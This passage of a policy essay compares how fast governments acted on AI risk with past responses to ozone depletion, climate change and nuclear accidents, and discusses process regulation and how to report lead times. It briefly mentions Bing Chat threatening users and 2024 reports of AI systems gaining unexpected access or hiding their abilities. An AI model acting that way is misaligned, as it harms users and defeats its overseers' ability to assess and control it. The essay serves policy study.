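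A framework treaty is also only a first step. The first binding protocol came 2 years after the framework for ozone and 5 years after it for climate. The AI convention has gone more than two years without one. Sixteen countries and the EU signed the convention in its first year, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) gives a total of 21 signatories, so only four joined in the second year. Slow ratification need not hold up a limit, however. The UN Environment Programme's *Ozone Timeline* shows that the ozone framework, the Vienna Convention, entered into force in September 1988, a year after governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol.

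### The hopeful reading

People who are hopeful about AI can measure the response time from the alarm of 2023. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply two years later, while Britain's climate law came twenty years after the summer of 1988. Other countries also acted early on AI. Casper and colleagues list South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, and Chinese rules from 2022 on recommendation algorithms and AI-generated media.

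Governments also passed these laws before any catastrophe. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a kind of early warning shot, in which a display of ability, rather than a disaster, prompted governments to act. The release led to amendments to the EU's AI Act and new AI safety institutes in several countries. By contrast, governments agreed to a binding duty to notify one another of nuclear accidents only after Chernobyl had spread fallout across Europe.

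The first AI laws did come quickly, but that speed measures how fast legislators can finish a law. The EU had started on its law before the warnings of 2023, and China's rules date from 2022, so they cannot have been a response to those warnings. The first ozone law also came quickly, yet CFC production was back at its 1974 level by 1987. Projections in Our World in Data's *Ozone Layer* show that even the Montreal Protocol's first targets would only have slowed the growth of emissions. Whether the early AI laws matter will therefore depend on whether governments tighten them.

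It is also too soon to know which of the recent AI actions will count, because every one in the table is less than three years old. The historian Spencer Weart made the same point about climate in *The Discovery of Global Warming* (2004). He treated 1988 as the dividing line between history and journalism because it is hard to tell which recent developments will matter in the long run.

### The worried reading

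People who are worried about AI can count from 1960, when an article by Wiener described how control could fail. On that count, the first limit on AI in any jurisdiction took 65 years, and the wait for an international limit is already more than twice as long as it was for climate change. Governments and researchers had decades to prepare, but nobody has shown that any measure has made AI less dangerous.

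But for much of that time there was almost no AI to limit. Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers, whereas manufacturers made more than 800,000 tonnes of CFCs in the year Molina and Rowland published, and the world was already burning coal and oil on a vast scale in 1965. Climate science had a similar gap after Arrhenius's work in 1896, when researchers learned almost nothing of value about global warming for more than half a century, according to Physics Today's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997).

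The complaint that the response to AI has been slow is stronger for research than for regulation. In 1970 Good asked only for an association to study intelligent machines and a discussion of safeguards. More than fifty years later, the interim report for governments still found little research on loss of control.

The lack of a clear outcome for AI is weak evidence of failure so far. Ozone-depleting emissions peaked 13 years after the hypothesis, and chlorine over Antarctica peaked about 26 years after it, so three years after the extinction statement is too early to expect a clear result. But the ozone researchers had production figures going back to 1934, whereas nobody yet keeps a data series that could date an outcome for AI, and waiting longer will not create one.

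### How a demand for evidence delays action

Hopeful and worried observers also disagree about how much proof governments should want before they act. Casper and colleagues argue that requiring strong evidence before acting delays the collection of that evidence. Developers hold much of the information about their systems and have reasons to keep it private. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because those documents can cause them to lose in court.

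Some harms are also difficult to study in a laboratory, and there is no record of an unprecedented harm until it happens. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth. Governments could wait indefinitely for evidence that only regulation would reveal.

Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process regulation sets requirements for how developers work, much as food companies must print nutrition facts. Thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but Casper and colleagues consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They propose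 fifteen process rules, including a register of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed (Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States) fully required independent risk assessments.

This distinction weakens the only row in the table where the response to AI compares well. The EU's duties are mostly process rules, whereas the American ban on CFC sprays was a substantive limit. If only substantive limits on the most capable AI models count, the first was the order against Anthropic, which lasted nineteen days.

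Casper and colleagues quote several people who favour waiting, and the case for waiting is reasonable. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". They also want a register and incident reporting, though they do not say what regulators should do about either. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, first wants to know how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no past data to check an estimate of catastrophe against. A law passed too early may also target the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues concede that computing power, which many proposed laws use as a threshold, can be a poor guide to danger. Their historical examples were all real hazards, so they cannot show how often acting early is a mistake.

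Casper and colleagues have the better argument about process rules, where a mistake mostly creates extra paperwork, but their opponents have the better argument about bans, where a mistake can do much more harm. California's record fits this division. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, and insisted on an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". SB 53, the law now in force, mostly requires developers to publish and report information. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen authors on Bommasani's article had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute its argument.

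Demanding strong proof can also make a response look faster by moving the warning date later, as with asbestos. For ozone, UNEP recalls that estimates of the likely damage varied widely from year to year after 1977, and that some people used the uncertainty to cast doubt on the whole hypothesis.

### Objections to comparing at all

**Most of the past cases are successes.** Writers on AI tend to choose hazards that led to action. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists twelve events from the history of other technologies and credits all but two with some change in policy or practice. AI Impacts warns that it did not check every case thoroughly, and it counts the Vienna Convention as a result of the ozone hole although the convention came first.

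The Option Space includes more hazards that led to no new treaty. Chernobyl led to two binding conventions within five months, and the ozone hole to a treaty within about two years. COVID-19 led to the WHO Pandemic Agreement in 2025, about five years after the pandemic began. After SARS in 2003, governments revised existing health rules but made no new treaty. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and the Fukushima disaster of 2011 led to no new binding agreement. ChatGPT, now four years old, has so far led to none, which is common among these cases.

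The objection therefore rules out any claim about how long a typical response takes. The comparison between AI and ozone is unaffected, because ozone's dates are the same whatever the reason for choosing it. But a response slower than ozone's may be no slower than usual.

**Nobody knows when AI will do its worst harm.** Without that date, nobody can calculate the warning margin or say whether the response is fast enough. If AI took as long as climate did to go from public salience to an international limit, the limit would come in 2032, which would be in time for harm in 2040 but too late for harm in 2030. The forecast for ozone was badly wrong even though chemists had a good mechanism, and forecasts for AI have a weaker basis. But the speed of the responses can still be compared, because that requires only the dates of the warnings and the actions.

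**Calendar years may be a misleading measure of delay when the hazard changes quickly.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes AI as faster-moving than climate change, so far more could change during a three-year wait. One alternative is to count how many times the hazard doubles during the wait. CSIRO puts fossil emissions at about 9 billion tonnes in 1960 and 38 billion in 2026, or about 2.1 doublings in 66 years (log₂(38/9)). If some measure of AI's abilities doubled every year, it would have doubled three times since the public alarm in 2023. By this count, AI's wait would be longer than climate's wait since 1960.

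Measuring lead time by the hazard's growth has its own problems. World production of the two main CFCs was about the same in 1987 as in 1974, so by this measure the response to ozone depletion would have taken no time, although chlorine was building up in the stratosphere throughout. For AI, the answer would depend on the measure chosen, and there is no generally agreed measure of danger. It is better to give the lead time in calendar years and report the growth of one named measure beside it. Rapid change in a hazard also does not prove that governments must fall behind, since the Chernobyl conventions took only five months.

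### Which dates suit which purpose?

A forecast of when governments will limit AI should start from a warning about as well supported as the past ones were. In 1974 other chemists could test parts of the ozone hypothesis, and in 1965 instruments on Hawaii were already recording the rise in carbon dioxide. The nearest match for AI is late 2024, when OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that working systems had gained unexpected access or hidden their abilities. Adding ozone's 13-year lead time to 2024 gives an international limit in 2037, and adding climate's 32 years gives 2056. Counting instead from when each hazard gained wide public attention gives 2025 based on ozone, which has already passed, and 2032 based on climate.

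Two past cases are too few to choose between these dates, so a forecaster should also compare the conditions then with those for AI. The Option Space concludes that treaties tend to follow a shock when trusted institutions and workable solutions already exist, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders and governments' interests align. After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency could draft the conventions quickly, and the Soviet Union was already a member. AI has no equivalent body, and it can be hard to tell whether a model, its operator or an attacker caused an accident. These findings favour the later dates, though The Option Space calls them a rough map, not a predictive model.

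Assigning blame requires a different starting point, the year in which particular decision-makers knew enough to act. For the governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration, that year is 2023 at the latest, because by signing it they acknowledged that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. Blaming them for inaction since 1960 would require evidence that officials had read Wiener and had reason to believe him over Samuel, who understood the program better. Companies may have known of particular dangers before governments did. If their lawyers discouraged them from keeping records, nobody may ever find out when they knew, which is another argument for making developers document risks.

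In The Option Space's cases, a binding agreement arrived within months, after several years or not at all, so plans need to allow for all three outcomes and not depend on an early treaty. Institutions also take time to build. In 1969, governments adopted the treaty that sets the rules for treaties, 20 years after the UN began work on it. Small early steps can save time later, even when they seem to lead nowhere. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. No treaty followed, but after the Chernobyl accident seven years later, the institute became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators.

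### How to report a lead time

A report of a lead time should name the hazard, both dates and what kind of date each one is, the jurisdiction, and whether the count is still running. The Option Space, for example, gives the Montreal Protocol as taking 14 years "from warnings to agreement" without naming the warning. The hypothesis of 1974 gives 13 years. The figure could be a slip or a count from 1973, when Lovelock reported CFCs in the air but saw no hazard in them, and a reader cannot tell which. With the missing details, three entries from the table would look like this:

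- Damage to the ozone layer from CFCs, worldwide: 13 years from the first hypothesis (1974) to the first binding international limit (1987). Finished.
- Climate change, worldwide: at least 31 years from the consensus on human influence (1995) to a lasting fall in emissions. Still running in December 2026.
- Loss of control of AI, worldwide: at least 3 years from public salience (2023) to a binding international limit. Still running in December 2026.

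If one of the dates does not exist, as with the date of an expert consensus on AI catastrophe, the report should call the lead time undefined and name the missing date.
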